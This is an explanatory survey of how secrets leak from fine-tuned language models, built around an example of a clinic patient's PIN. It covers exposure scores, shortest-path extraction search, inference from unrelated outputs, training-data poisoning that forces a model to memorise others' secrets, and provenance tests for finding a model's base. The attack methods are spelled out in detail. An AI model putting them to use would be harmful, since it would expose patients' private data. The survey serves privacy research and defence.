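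Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* that ranking possible values by probability can reveal a secret number even when a model's ordinary output does not. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it, one character at a time. Researchers call an artificial secret planted like this a canary. They then ranked all one billion nine-digit versions of the sentence by probability. The true one came first, with a probability of about one in 25,000, roughly 15 times that of the runner-up. But someone who typed the first four words and always took the most likely next digit would have missed it, because the most likely first digit was 0.

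### Measuring how far a secret stands out

Carlini and colleagues measure this with a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

For a four-digit PIN, log₂ 10,000 is 13.29. If 4471 ranks first, its exposure is 13.29 − 0 = 13.29 bits, the maximum. If it ranks fifth, its exposure is 13.29 − 2.32 = 10.97 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Without the model, an attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average to find the PIN, and with the ranking, as many guesses as the PIN's rank. On a patient portal that allows five attempts, the attacker would find the PIN whether it ranked first or fifth.

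A low exposure is weak evidence about whether a model has learned a PIN. If a model has learned nothing about a PIN, the PIN is equally likely to have any rank, and its expected exposure is about 1.44 bits, as *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. One in eight such PINs would reach 3 bits by chance.

The score also depends on the candidates. *TRAP* (2026) compares real personal details with up to 63 decoys of the same type, so the exposure can't exceed 6 bits. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) plants network addresses and similar identifiers and ranks each against 100 variants, which allows up to 6.66 bits. A top score in a small set is weak evidence that an attacker could pick the value out of all the possibilities. For example, a PIN that ranked 100th out of 10,000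 would still have about a 53% chance of beating 63 random decoys.

Only someone who already knows the PIN can calculate its exposure, so the clinic can use the score but an attacker can't. The attacker sees a ranked list of candidates, and some PIN will be at the top even if the model has memorised none of them. A large gap between the first and second candidates is a useful clue that the model has memorised the first. Comparing the ranking with the base model's also helps, since 1234 may rank highly just because it is a common PIN.

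A model may not generate a secret even if the secret has high exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures exposure and generation separately, and uses the exposure ranking to detect slight memorisation that doesn't show up in generated text.

### Searching without trying every number

An attacker can score all 10,000 PINs with 1,111 queries instead of 10,000 if the teacher writes numbers one digit at a time and the server returns the log-probabilities of the next token. The first query gives the probability of every first digit, 10 more cover the second digit, 100 cover the third, and 1,000 cover the fourth. A list of 20 log-probabilities per query would probably be long enough to include all ten digits, since few other tokens are likely after "your PIN is".

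Carlini and colleagues reduce the number of queries much further with a shortest-path search, which always extends the most probable partial number. Suppose that, after "Mrs Adeyemi, your PIN is", the teacher gives 0 a probability of 0.40 and 4 a probability of 0.30, and the other eight digits share the rest equally. Always taking the most probable digit would lead to a wrong PIN that starts with 0. The search also tries 0 first, but all ten digits are equally likely to come next, so each two-digit start beginning with 0 has a probability of only 0.04. The search then goes back to 4 and finds that "44" has a probability of 0.27, "447" 0.26 and "4471" 0.25. It can stop after these five queries because adding digits never raises a probability and no unfinished number is above 0.04.

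On a fully memorised nine-digit canary, this search took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Extraction depended closely on exposure. With about a billion candidates, for which the maximum is 30 bits, it always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the maximum because the experimenters fitted a curve to a sample of scores.)

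An attacker who sees only text could still get Mrs Adeyemi's PIN in this example. About a quarter of sampled replies would give 4471, and no other PIN would appear often. But a secret with a probability of one in 25,000, like the planted number, would take tens of thousands of replies to appear once. Scores therefore matter most for secrets that the model has memorised weakly.

### What changes the odds

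Repetition usually helps the attacker. Carlini and colleagues planted a social security number in a translation model's training set of 100,000 sentence pairs. One copy made the number about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and with four copies the model memorised it completely. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Even 10,000 copies of a canary in that training data produced an exposure of only 10 bits.

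Each extra pass through the training data has a similar effect to adding another copy of the secret. In a small model trained on a tenth of the financial news, a canary that appeared once had an exposure of 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three. A company that fine-tunes for three epochs on 8,000 letters is much closer to the case of this small model than to Smart Compose.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as one of the strongest influences on memorisation. But *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the fine-tuning data poorly predicted whether a model memorised it. Both may be right, because in most canary experiments only the number of copies varies, whereas real names and account numbers also differ in how predictable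 they are and in their surrounding text.

Secrets that nobody planted can leak too. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of several employees of the energy company Enron. They recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested.

The number of candidates depends on what the attacker knows about the secret's format. A PIN known to be a day and a month has 366 candidates, while a PIN known only to have between four and six digits has 1,110,000.

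Knowing the surrounding text also makes the ranking more accurate. In one test, a canary had an exposure of 6.1 bits when the experimenters scored the digits alone and 7.5 bits when they also supplied the characters on either side, which reduces the number of guesses needed by a factor of about 2.6. In models trained on numbers with dashes between the digits, exposure reached 11.1 bits. Knowing part of the secret helps even more. Another model had trained on the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and when the experimenters supplied the first few digits, it produced the rest.

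At the clinic, the patient's name is probably the most important part of the known text, since hundreds of letters may contain the words "your PIN is".

### Why more candidates require a better test

An attacker can also use membership inference to pick out the PIN. They make 10,000 versions of the letter, one for each possible PIN, and test whether each was in the training data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves the conditions under which a similar search recovers real training records. In that search, the attacker tests every candidate on a list and keeps the ones that pass.

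Suppose there are N candidates and the test wrongly passes a share β of those that were not in the training data. The expected number of wrong candidates that pass is at most Nβ, so a test that works on a short list can pass too many wrong candidates to be useful on a long one.

At the 1% error rate that Wang and colleagues used for the loss ratio, a test would pass about 100 wrong four-digit PINs along with the right one. Keeping the chance of passing any wrong PIN below one in ten would require an error rate of at most one in 100,000. For a nine-digit number, the rate would have to be at most one in 10 billion.

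The 1% figure is probably too optimistic for PINs, because Wang and colleagues measured it on unrelated texts. The wrong versions of Mrs Adeyemi's letter differ from the real one only in the PIN, so a test that responds to its wording would pass many of them. The billion-number ranking had the same problem on a smaller scale: the two runners-up, 281265117 and 281265011, each differed from the true number by one digit.

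Levi and Dagan's theorem uses n²/δ candidates for n training records, where δ controls the permitted chance of failure, so the same candidate is unlikely to enter the training set twice. The test's error rate must be on the order of δ²/n². With 8,000 records and a δ of 0.1, there are 640 million candidates and the error rate must be about one in 6 billion. The attacker then recovers, on average, nearly as many records as the test detects, usually with no false ones.

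The theorem assumes a worst case in which the attacker designs the data distribution, knows its parameters, and draws up the list from which the training records come. An outsider at the clinic has no such control, although the PIN's format does provide a list of candidates.

Levi and Dagan also cover data with too many possible values to list. They divide the values into categories and use the trained model to calculate one likely candidate in each, so the attacker tests only those candidates. The digit-by-digit search for a PIN similarly avoids testing every possible value. But Levi and Dagan prove their second result for a simple kind of convex optimisation problem, which is very different from training a language model.

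### Finding a PIN in lists of unrelated numbers

Ranking the versions of a sentence requires the attacker to ask about the secret. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) ranked 10,000 PINs without asking about the PIN. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, with an instruction not to reveal it, and asked the model for lists of ten random even numbers. They discarded any list that contained the PIN, the same digits in another order, or a number that differed from the PIN by one digit.

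The PIN still had a slight effect on which numbers the model chose. To detect it, the attacker inserts a candidate PIN s into the same prompt, written c(s), and runs a copy of the model on a list y that the original model produced. The score is the average log-probability of the T tokens in the list:

ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) Σₜ ln P(yₜ | c(s), y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The copy scores s by calculating how likely the observed list would have been if s were the PIN, without generating anything new. The attacker adds up each candidate's scores over all the lists and chooses the PIN with the highest total.

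Suppose three lists score −1.90, −2.05 and −1.96 with 4471 in the prompt, and −1.93, −2.03 and −2.01 with 1234. The second list scores higher with 1234, the wrong PIN, but 4471 has the higher total, −5.91 compared with −5.97. Using more lists makes it less likely that chance will outweigh the small effect of the PIN.

One of the remaining lists was enough to tell apart four known PINs and a prompt with no password more than 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One list wasn't enough to find a PIN among 10,000. In trials with 12 PINs, Bhardwaj and colleagues identified none exactly from one or three lists, but half from 20. They then fixed the method and tested it on 50 new PINs, with about 20 lists for each.

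| Position of the true PIN | Number of PINs | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 of 50 | 13.29 bits |
| In the first five | 36 of 50 | At least 10.97 bits |
| In the first ten | 42 of 50 | At least 9.97 bits |

With five attempts at the patient portal, this attacker would get in for 36 of the 50 PINs. Scoring every possible PIN on 20 lists would have taken 200,000 runs of the model per secret, so the experimenters first cut the candidates to about 300. This step eliminated four of the true PINs, and a full search might have found some of them.

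The attack depends on the model having some choice in what it writes. When the experimenters asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly the same whatever the PIN, and the attack did no better than guessing. Results also varied between models. In smaller tests, the attack recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of these models also worked less well than scoring them with Qwen.

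The PIN in this experiment was in the prompt, and the model had never trained on it. The attack therefore takes little compute, because testing a candidate PIN only requires changing four digits in the prompt and rerunning a copy of the model. The attacker needs the model's weights and the wording of the prompt.

Mrs Adeyemi's PIN is in the teacher's weights. To apply the same method, an attacker would have to fine-tune 10,000 copies of the base model, each on a set of letters with a different PIN, and find the copy that gives the teacher's unrelated outputs the highest probability. The attacker would need the other 7,999 letters and the clinic's training settings. Random differences between training runs could also easily be larger than the effect of one PIN. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's letters to other patients reveal her PIN. An attacker who can get the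 scores still needs little compute for the direct approach, which is to rank 10,000 versions of the sentence about her.

### Making a model memorise somebody else's secret

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) also studies secrets in the weights, but its attacker interferes with training. The attacker knows the text around a secret, such as "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number, and adds about 100 decoy records with the same text and random numbers.

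In the most powerful version, the attacker can also change the training objective to

ordinary loss − α × loss on the decoys

where α sets the strength of the attack. Training now lowers the loss on the true record and raises it on the decoys. A model that had learned only what social security numbers look like would treat them all alike. To satisfy both parts of the objective, it has to learn the true number.

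An attacker who can only contribute data has to get the same effect from ordinary training. Al Mamun and colleagues place a few tokens before each decoy, chosen so that training on the altered record changes the weights in roughly the direction that makes the model worse at predicting the decoy without those tokens. To find the tokens, the attacker needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's.

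They also tested federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. One of the ten participants was the attacker, and the secrets belonged to the others. In each setting, they targeted 100 secrets per model across nine models, from DistilGPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| What the attacker controls | Secrets with probability above 0.1 | Secrets with probability above 0.5 |
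|---|---|---|
| Nothing, one organisation trains | 0–15% | 0–1% |
| Training objective and some data | 100% | 99–100% |
| Some data | 92–100% | 54–100% |
| Nothing, ten organisations train | 0–23% | 0–7% |
| One of ten organisations | 97–100% | 83–100% |

A secret with a probability of 0.1 per reply has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten replies, so the attacker needs only ordinary queries after training.

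At the clinic, a neighbouring practice that contributes letters could try the data-only version of the attack. It would have to submit about 100 decoy letters addressed to Mrs Adeyemi, each with a different PIN and a string of odd tokens in front, which anyone who checked the letters would probably notice. In a test on GPT-2 Small, 100 decoys raised the probability of one number to 0.44, but 50 raised it to only 0.09, and using 500 or 1,000 also weakened the attack. The experimenters also trained the model for 20 epochs, far more than the three or four in most of the extraction experiments.

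The results without an attack are less reassuring than they look, because they count only secrets that the model would write fairly often. In the same test on GPT-2 Small, the true nine-digit number had a probability of 0.003 before any poisoning. At most 333 numbers can each have a probability that high, so the true one was among the top 333 out of a billion. Its exposure was at least 21.5 bits, even though the model would have written it in only about three of every 1,000 replies.

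Al Mamun and colleagues propose a ranking of their own, based on how sharply the loss rises when a few digits change. For each candidate, they calculate

(average loss on near copies − loss on the candidate) / loss on the candidate

If the PIN 4471 has a loss of 2 and PINs that differ from it by one digit have an average loss of 8, its score is 3. Ranking candidates by this score revealed a poisoned secret in some models trained with differential privacy, a defence that limits the influence of any one record.

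### Recovering what a model seems to have forgotten

The attacker in *Sleeping Secrets*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), took no part in the original training but has a full copy of the finished model and can fine-tune it further. The clinic's customers can't do this, but anyone could if the clinic published its model.

Li and colleagues trained models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They then trained the models further on Wikipedia text, after which the models gave fewer correct addresses. The attacker asks such a model for people's addresses, collecting several answers for each name, and then fine-tunes it on the 50 answers with the highest average token probability, whether or not they are correct.

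These weight changes recovered between 6 and 21 more of 100 target addresses in six models. The largest gain was in GPT-2 Medium, which went from 42 to 63. To check that the model wasn't just guessing better, the experimenters applied the same changes to a version that had never trained on the target addresses. That version got 13 right both before and after the changes, so the gain depended on what the first model had learned earlier.

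The 13 correct guesses were possible because the experimenters had derived each person's name from the address, so someone called Alice Smith probably has an address that starts with "alice.smith". When the experimenters left out addresses at Enron's own domain, an earlier version of the attack raised recovery only from 46.0% to 46.7%. The attack therefore seems to work best when the answers follow a pattern.

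A PIN follows no pattern, so the closest comparison is a test in which Li and colleagues paired invented names with random 12-character addresses. The model gave 95% of the addresses correctly at first and 1% after the Wikipedia training. The attack left recovery at 1%, and the earlier version raised it only to 2%.

That test counted only addresses that the model wrote out in full, so it doesn't show how highly the correct ones still ranked. There are far too many possible random 12-character addresses to score one by one. But there are only 10,000 possible PINs, so someone who had the clinic's model could score them all, even if further training had stopped the model from writing Mrs Adeyemi's PIN.

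## Do same-architecture experiments overstate practical extraction?

The attacker needed a copy of Qwen3-8B to rank 10,000 PINs using that model's lists of even numbers. Many of the most striking results about private fine-tuning come from experiments that gave the attacker a similar advantage. The students that learned school mathematics from logits, those that learned an invented mapping from word lists, and the GPT-2 students that learned memorised labels all started as copies of their teacher's base model. An attacker, such as a rival clinic, that starts from a different model might extract much less.

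Researchers often call such tests "same-architecture", but the teacher and student shared much more than an architecture. Two models with the same arrangement of layers can still differ in size, in how they split text into tokens, in their pretraining data and its order, and in the random initial weights they had before pretraining. Only a student that starts from the clinic's exact base model matches the teacher in all of these respects.

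| Attack | What the attacker's model must share with the teacher |
|---|---|
| Train a student on the teacher's text | Nothing |
| Train a student on the teacher's scores | At least part of the vocabulary |
| Rely on the shared-start theorem | The exact base model |
| Solve for the weights of a linear teacher | The form and size of the model |
| Compare the teacher with a reference model | Ideally the base model, though a substitute can work |
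| Score possible PINs against unrelated outputs | Everything, including the final weights |

The "start" in the shared-start theorem is the point where private fine-tuning began, which for the clinic is the finished base model. Two models that began pretraining with the same random weights but were pretrained on their data in a different order do not meet the theorem's condition.

Memorised labels can leak from a teacher to a student that doesn't share its starting weights, at least when the teacher is linear. Behrens and Zdeborová solved for the student's weights directly, so the student had no starting weights. Their GPT-2 test doesn't show whether the same holds for language models, because its teacher and students started from the same pretrained model.

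### A student smaller than its teacher

Nie and colleagues ran one test with models of different sizes. The teacher was a Qwen3-1.7B model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and the student was Qwen3-0.6B, which uses the same tokenizer. They trained the student on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, and under top-K access it received 20 scores per position.

The paper also repeats its usual test on two Llama models and calls this a cross-family test, but no Qwen student learned from a Llama teacher or vice versa. Each result lists a single Llama model, so the students were presumably copies of their teachers' base models. These runs show that the same-family result holds in a second family, but not what happens when the teacher and student come from different families.

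For each test, the table gives the KL closure, which is the share of the control student's divergence from the teacher that each method removed.

| Teacher | Student | Top-K, sparse method | Top-K, ranking method | All logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | Same base | −14% | 60% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | Probably same base | −65% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wikipedia | Probably same base | −84% | 40% | 60% |
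| Qwen3-1.7B, Wikipedia | Qwen3-0.6B | −160% | −7% | 8.4% |

With the smaller student, both top-K methods did worse than training without a teacher, and full logits barely helped. The student's most likely token matched the teacher's 67.97% of the time after training with full logits and 67.92% after training without the teacher. In the Llama-3.2-1B test, full logits raised this agreement from 66.2% to 78.1%.

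The Llama rows are a fairer comparison for the 8.4% than the 97% in the top row. In those tests, as in the cross-size one, the teacher's "private" data were Wikipedia articles, and the control student trained on Wikipedia too. The control could therefore learn much of what the teacher had learned without seeing the teacher's scores, which left less for the other students to gain. Even compared with the Llama rows, the drop is large, from between 60% and 77% to 8.4%.

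The 8.4% also doesn't measure how much of the private fine-tuning reached the student. When both models start from the same base, fine-tuning accounts for the whole difference between them. But Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B already differed before fine-tuning, and the smaller student may be unable to imitate the larger model's better general predictions. Nie and colleagues don't report how far apart the two base models were, so the private part of the change could have transferred well or not at all.

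Neither the cross-size test nor the Llama tests measured PVR, so they don't show whether a different student would have regained less of a private skill. Nie and colleagues suggest that their same-size results are probably an upper bound on what prompt-only attacks achieve in practice. That is a sensible guess for an attacker who has only next-token scores and the wrong base model, but it shouldn't be extended to their most successful attack, which trained the student on solutions the teacher wrote. Attackers can train almost any model on text, and a small Qwen student made large gains in competition mathematics by learning from GPT-5.2, a model from a different company.

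### Preferences that cross between models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what the two models need to share. It repeats the experiment in which a teacher model passes on a liking for an animal through number sequences, using pairs of models that share some properties and differ in others.

The published variants of the Pythia models are supposed to differ only in their initial weights, but Tang and colleagues found that the variants started from the same weights, so they retrained two models themselves.

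For each pair, they tried many training settings and counted a run as successful if the student named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. These are the results for dogs:

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact base model | 96% | 49.0 points | 98.9 points |
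| Size, data and initial weights, but not data order | 54% | 10.4 | 85.7 |
| Size, data and data order, but not initial weights | 28% | 3.3 | 29.2 |
| Size and data only | 14% | 5.6 | 61.1 |
| Family and data, but not size | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Similar tokenizers only (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The paper's main summary gives a median of 35.3 points for the same Pythia model and 2.5 points across architectures, but the first figure pools four animals and the second covers only dogs. For dogs, the medians are 49.0 and 2.5, so the effect is about 20 times weaker across architectures. This ratio understates the difference because the medians exclude failed runs, and 86% of the runs between Pythia and OLMo failed.

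Still, some transfer occurred in every condition, and more runs succeeded than chance can explain. This contradicts Hadley and Gultepe, who concluded that the teacher and student must share initial weights for transfer to occur. But the teacher and student in their noise experiment always had the same noisy weights, so Hadley and Gultepe never tested a pair with different initial weights.

Sharing the architecture matters much less than sharing the exact model. Sharing initial weights helped somewhat in the Pythia family but made no detectable difference among the OLMo models, where a student built from the teacher's exact base model again did far better than the rest.

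In 70 of 72 comparisons that kept the Pythia teacher and its numbers fixed, the student from the teacher's own base model also stayed ahead at every stage of training. In the other two, its preference faded and a student from a different base overtook it. Tang and colleagues often got their strongest results between different Pythia models only after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

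### Why probabilities gave a different answer

The same-model advantage disappeared with soft labels, where students that shared the teacher's base model did no better on average than the others. Training on documents about an animal had given each teacher a preference for it. The student then continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its full next-token probabilities at every position as training targets. Tang and colleagues tested all 100 ordered pairs of ten Pythia-160M models with both bears and lions, and every student showed a stronger preference for the animal than its control did.

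They then tried 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family, including Pythia with AMD's version of OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Where the vocabularies differed, they used only the tokens on which both models agreed. The preference for bears clearly transferred in 26 of the 30 pairs. In 13, the student learned more from a teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own.

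Much of this happens because a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text unrelated to animals, and a student trained on the full probabilities can learn that directly. To test this, Tang and colleagues limited the training targets to the teacher's ten most likely tokens, then removed 43 spellings of animal names. Transfer within the same model fell sharply but stayed above the control, while transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

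Two effects are probably at work. Any student with a compatible vocabulary can learn information that is explicit in the teacher's scores, even without a shared base model. Learning information hidden in unrelated tokens depends much more on having the same base model. Students in *Beyond Owls* learned the invented mapping in this second way, from probabilities with the numbers removed, so a student from another model family might well have learned nothing.

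All of these tests also used preferences for animals, trees or colours, which are much simpler than the ability to draft a clinic's letters.

### PINs and the wrong scoring model

Scoring PINs against unrelated lists seems even more sensitive to the choice of model. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* reports a smaller test in which the prompt contained one of six PINs, or none, and the task was to identify which from a single list of numbers. When each model scored its own lists, accuracy was 68.6% for Qwen3-8B, 59.1% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

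When Phi or OLMo scored Qwen's lists, accuracy fell well below 68.6%. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't give the exact figures, so the attack may have been weaker or may have failed entirely. They also didn't test Qwen on the other models' lists. They conclude that the effect doesn't carry over between model families, which is plausible because the attack relies on tiny shifts in probability that a PIN causes in one model.

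An outsider at the clinic would probably be in between. The clinic's base model resembles the teacher far more than Phi resembles Qwen, though it isn't the teacher itself. The experiment didn't include such a pair.

None of this affects the direct attack on Mrs Adeyemi's PIN, which uses the teacher's own probabilities and doesn't need a second model.

### Can an outsider find the right base model?

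Attackers can often get the base model, which weakens the case against same-base experiments. If a clinic downloaded its base model from a public site, anyone else can too. If a company instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, outsiders can query GPT-4.1 but can't initialize a student model with its weights.

An outsider first has to find out which model the clinic downloaded. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' text output. It sends the same short random prompts to the unknown model, a suspected parent and several unrelated models, then compares the next token from each. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way.

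Suppose the clinic's model agrees with one open model on 640 of 1,000 prompts, and with each unrelated model on at most 430. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the test checks whether the clinic's model agrees significantly more often with the suspected parent than with each of the others. On two collections totaling over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents. These models had at most 4 billion parameters. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's resemblance to its parent.

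The method can also fail when the two models receive prompts in different formats, as often happens when one is a raw base model and the other is a chat assistant trained from it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested it alongside several others. The method's AUC was 0.988 when both models received raw text but 0.556, hardly better than guessing, when the formats differed. Another method, from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), had an AUC of only 0.516 with mixed formats.

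Stemma, their own method, tests whether an unknown model shares a candidate base model's mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 that the base model confidently answers with the same wrong option, however the options are ordered. An unrelated model must rarely choose that option. The outsider then asks the unknown model these 40 questions. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B's instruction-tuned descendant gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of them. Qwen3-1.7B, which isn't a descendant, did so on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

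Across 770 pairs of public models with up to 14 billion parameters, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones. In a second test that varied the system prompts, sampling settings and added documents, it detected 93.5%. Stemma needs the candidate model's logits to choose its questions, but anyone can compute logits for an open model. It needs only text from the clinic's server, so hiding the scores wouldn't prevent detection.

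These figures are for recognising a model's family, which is easier than identifying the exact base model. Zhang's group counted two models as related if they came from the same lineage, so matching a raw model to its instruction-tuned version was correct, and the clinic might have started from either. An outsider who screened 300 unrelated open models would also get about three false matches at the 1% error rate. However, a wrong guess wastes little more than computing time, and an attacker could try every model on a shortlist of five or ten.

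Transfer may also work when the student's and teacher's starting weights don't match exactly. Tang and colleagues transferred preferences between pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and some later checkpoints learned more from a teacher's numbers than the checkpoint the teacher was built on. However, later pretraining isn't the same as instruction tuning.

The same-base experiments therefore describe a realistic attack on a company that fine-tunes a popular open model. Neither identification method was tested against a company that disguises its model, and an outsider facing a private or heavily altered base would be in the same position as the Qwen3-0.6B student.

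### What the attacker knows in advance

Some other ways experiments can be unrealistic probably matter more than the shared base. Attackers nearly always start with a prior, meaning what they know or believe about the data before seeing any output. In theory, an attack without a prior can be hopeless.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that tries to reconstruct training examples from the weights of a small classifier. After long training, the weights of such a network approach a weighted sum of contributions from individual examples. The attack searches for a set of examples whose weighted contributions would add up to the observed weights.

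Refael and colleagues prove that infinitely many false training sets fit the model as well as the real one. For example, suppose one patient has a ferritin level of 9. Two imaginary patients with levels of 7 and 11, each counted at half weight, make the same total contribution, since ½ × 7 + ½ × 11 = 9. As long as all three patients activate the same parts of the network and have the same label, the attacker can't tell the real patient from the imaginary pair. If the real examples don't vary in every possible direction, some of the false sets can be arbitrarily far from the real one.

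They also ran the attack on artificial data and small photographs. The less the attacker knew about the range of the data, the further the reconstructions were from the real examples. More thorough training also made the attack harder, although extra epochs make attacks on language models easier.

This attacker had the weights of a simple network, so the results don't show how often an attack on the clinic's outputs would succeed. But the clinic's outputs pose a similar problem. Many different sets of letters could have led to nearly the same scores, so an attacker has to know something about letters to choose between them.

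The PIN example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the teacher's scores, compared with the base model's, favour 4471 over 1234 by 20 to 1. If the clinic assigns PINs at random, 4471 is 20 times as likely to be right. But if patients choose their own, perhaps one in ten picks 1234 and one in 10,000 picks 4471. Then 1234 is 1,000 times as likely before the attacker sees the scores, and still 50 times as likely afterwards.

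The prior knowledge assumed in the experiments ranges from ordinary, such as knowing that a PIN has four digits, to far-fetched, such as having the exact details of four fifths of the clinic's patients. Strong prior knowledge can also make a leak look larger than it is, as with the Enron email addresses that a model could predict from people's names.

### Training that few companies would do

Memorisation tests may exaggerate the number of training epochs more than any other condition. Behrens and Zdeborová trained their GPT-2 teacher for 100 epochs on random sequences and its students for 200. They acknowledge that artificial data and simple models limit how far their findings apply to real tasks. A company that fine-tunes for three epochs is far from those conditions, and the extraction results in *Pandora's White-Box* show that even one extra epoch can make a large difference.

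Small models could bias the results in either direction. In that experiment, the 7-billion-parameter models generally yielded more texts than the smallest one, so tests on tiny models may understate how much a modern teacher memorises. Tests of copied skills are harder to interpret, because a skill that a 0.6-billion-parameter model can learn from 2,000 solutions may be unusually easy.

### Where the tests may be too gentle

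An attacker can choose the student model, and researchers have tested few of the options. The cross-size Qwen test used a large teacher and a small student, which may be the harder direction for transfer. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label tests, Pythia-160M transferred its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to a copy of itself, but little transferred when the larger models were the teachers and Pythia-160M was the student. A rival clinic with enough computing power would have no reason to choose a student smaller than the teacher.

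Short training can also hide a leak. The average preference transferred between different Pythia models was still rising when the experiment ended after 25,000 steps, whereas transfer within the same model had usually peaked by halfway. Nie and colleagues stopped their cross-size test after 2,000 steps.

Most experiments also use one attack at a time. Bhardwaj and colleagues ranked the 10,000 possible PINs with two methods, which missed different ones. On the 12 PINs used for development, their main test setting placed 7 within the first five guesses. Alternating guesses from the two rankings found 11 of the 12 within five. The later test on 50 new PINs used only one method, so an attacker who combined both might have found more.

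## Which defences reduce the leak, and what do they cost?

The clinic's cheapest defence is to return text without scores. This makes the teacher's exact probabilities much harder to copy, because sampled replies reveal little about rare words. It protects the teacher's skill far less, since student models in Nie and colleagues' study regained 96% of the mathematics improvement from written solutions alone. It doesn't reliably protect the training examples either, since a dishonest provider in Zhang and colleagues' study recovered up to 76% of the private instructions from text alone.

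Hiding the scores helps most when the teacher has only weakly memorised a secret such as Mrs Adeyemi's PIN, because a well-memorised PIN will appear in the teacher's replies to the right prompt anyway.

Returning fewer scores (a smaller K) raises U_K, the worst-case uncertainty about the whole distribution, but does less to protect a memorised secret, because the secret tends to be near the top of the list. In the earlier search for 4471, the correct first digit ranked second and each later digit ranked first, so two log-probabilities per query would have been enough to recover the PIN.

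Rounding has a similar weakness. If the server rounds each log-probability to one decimal place, the errors partly cancel, and the total for a 20-token sentence is typically off by about 0.13. The real ferritin sentence had a loss 17 lower under the teacher than under the base model, so this rounding wouldn't hide the difference. Rounding the probabilities themselves to whole percentages removes more information, because every token with a probability below half a percent then appears as zero. Behrens and Zdeborová's student models depended heavily on such small values.

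### Adding noise

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* tested whether random noise could protect PINs in a prompt. While Qwen3-8B wrote lists of even numbers, the experimenters added noise to the logits of the 22 tokens that make up numbers. The attack recovered 4 of 6 PINs without noise, 1 of 6 with noise of standard deviation 2, and none at standard deviation 4.

Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, measures how much the noise worsens the model's predictions. On Wikipedia text, the stronger noise raised perplexity from 8.30 to 10.27, a factor of 1.24. Applying the same noise to every token in the vocabulary raised it by a factor of about 30.

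Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the noise works, because the runs without noise used 16-bit weights and the noisy runs used 8-bit weights. Their main test allows a rough check, since it used 8-bit weights without noise. It recovered 24 of 50 PINs. At that rate, an attack on six PINs would recover none about 2% of the time, and at most one about 13% of the time. The stronger noise therefore probably helped, but the result for the weaker noise could easily be due to chance.

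This noise would also harm the clinic more than Wikipedia perplexity suggests, because the clinic's letters contain test results and doses. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 and the other nine digits share the rest. With the stronger noise, a wrong digit would rank above the right one about four times in ten.

The clinic could instead leave the text unchanged and add noise to the scores it returns. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Reusing the same noise for the same prompt prevents this, but the attacker can get new noise by rewording the prompt slightly.

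### Cleaning the data

Output limits leave the secrets in the teacher's weights. To keep them out, the clinic could replace every PIN in its letters with a placeholder before training and have ordinary software fill in the real numbers later. The teacher can't reveal PINs that weren't in its training data, and it can learn to write letters without them.

Cleaning works only for the secrets that the clinic finds. If each of the 8,000 letters contains a PIN and the software misses 1% of the PINs, 80 remain. Test results and diagnoses are harder to remove because the teacher has to learn from them. Cleaning also doesn't stop a competitor from copying the skill.

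Removing duplicate letters should also help, since repetition usually strengthens memorisation. But a search for identical letters would miss a PIN repeated in different letters to the same patient, so the clinic should look for repeated secrets too.

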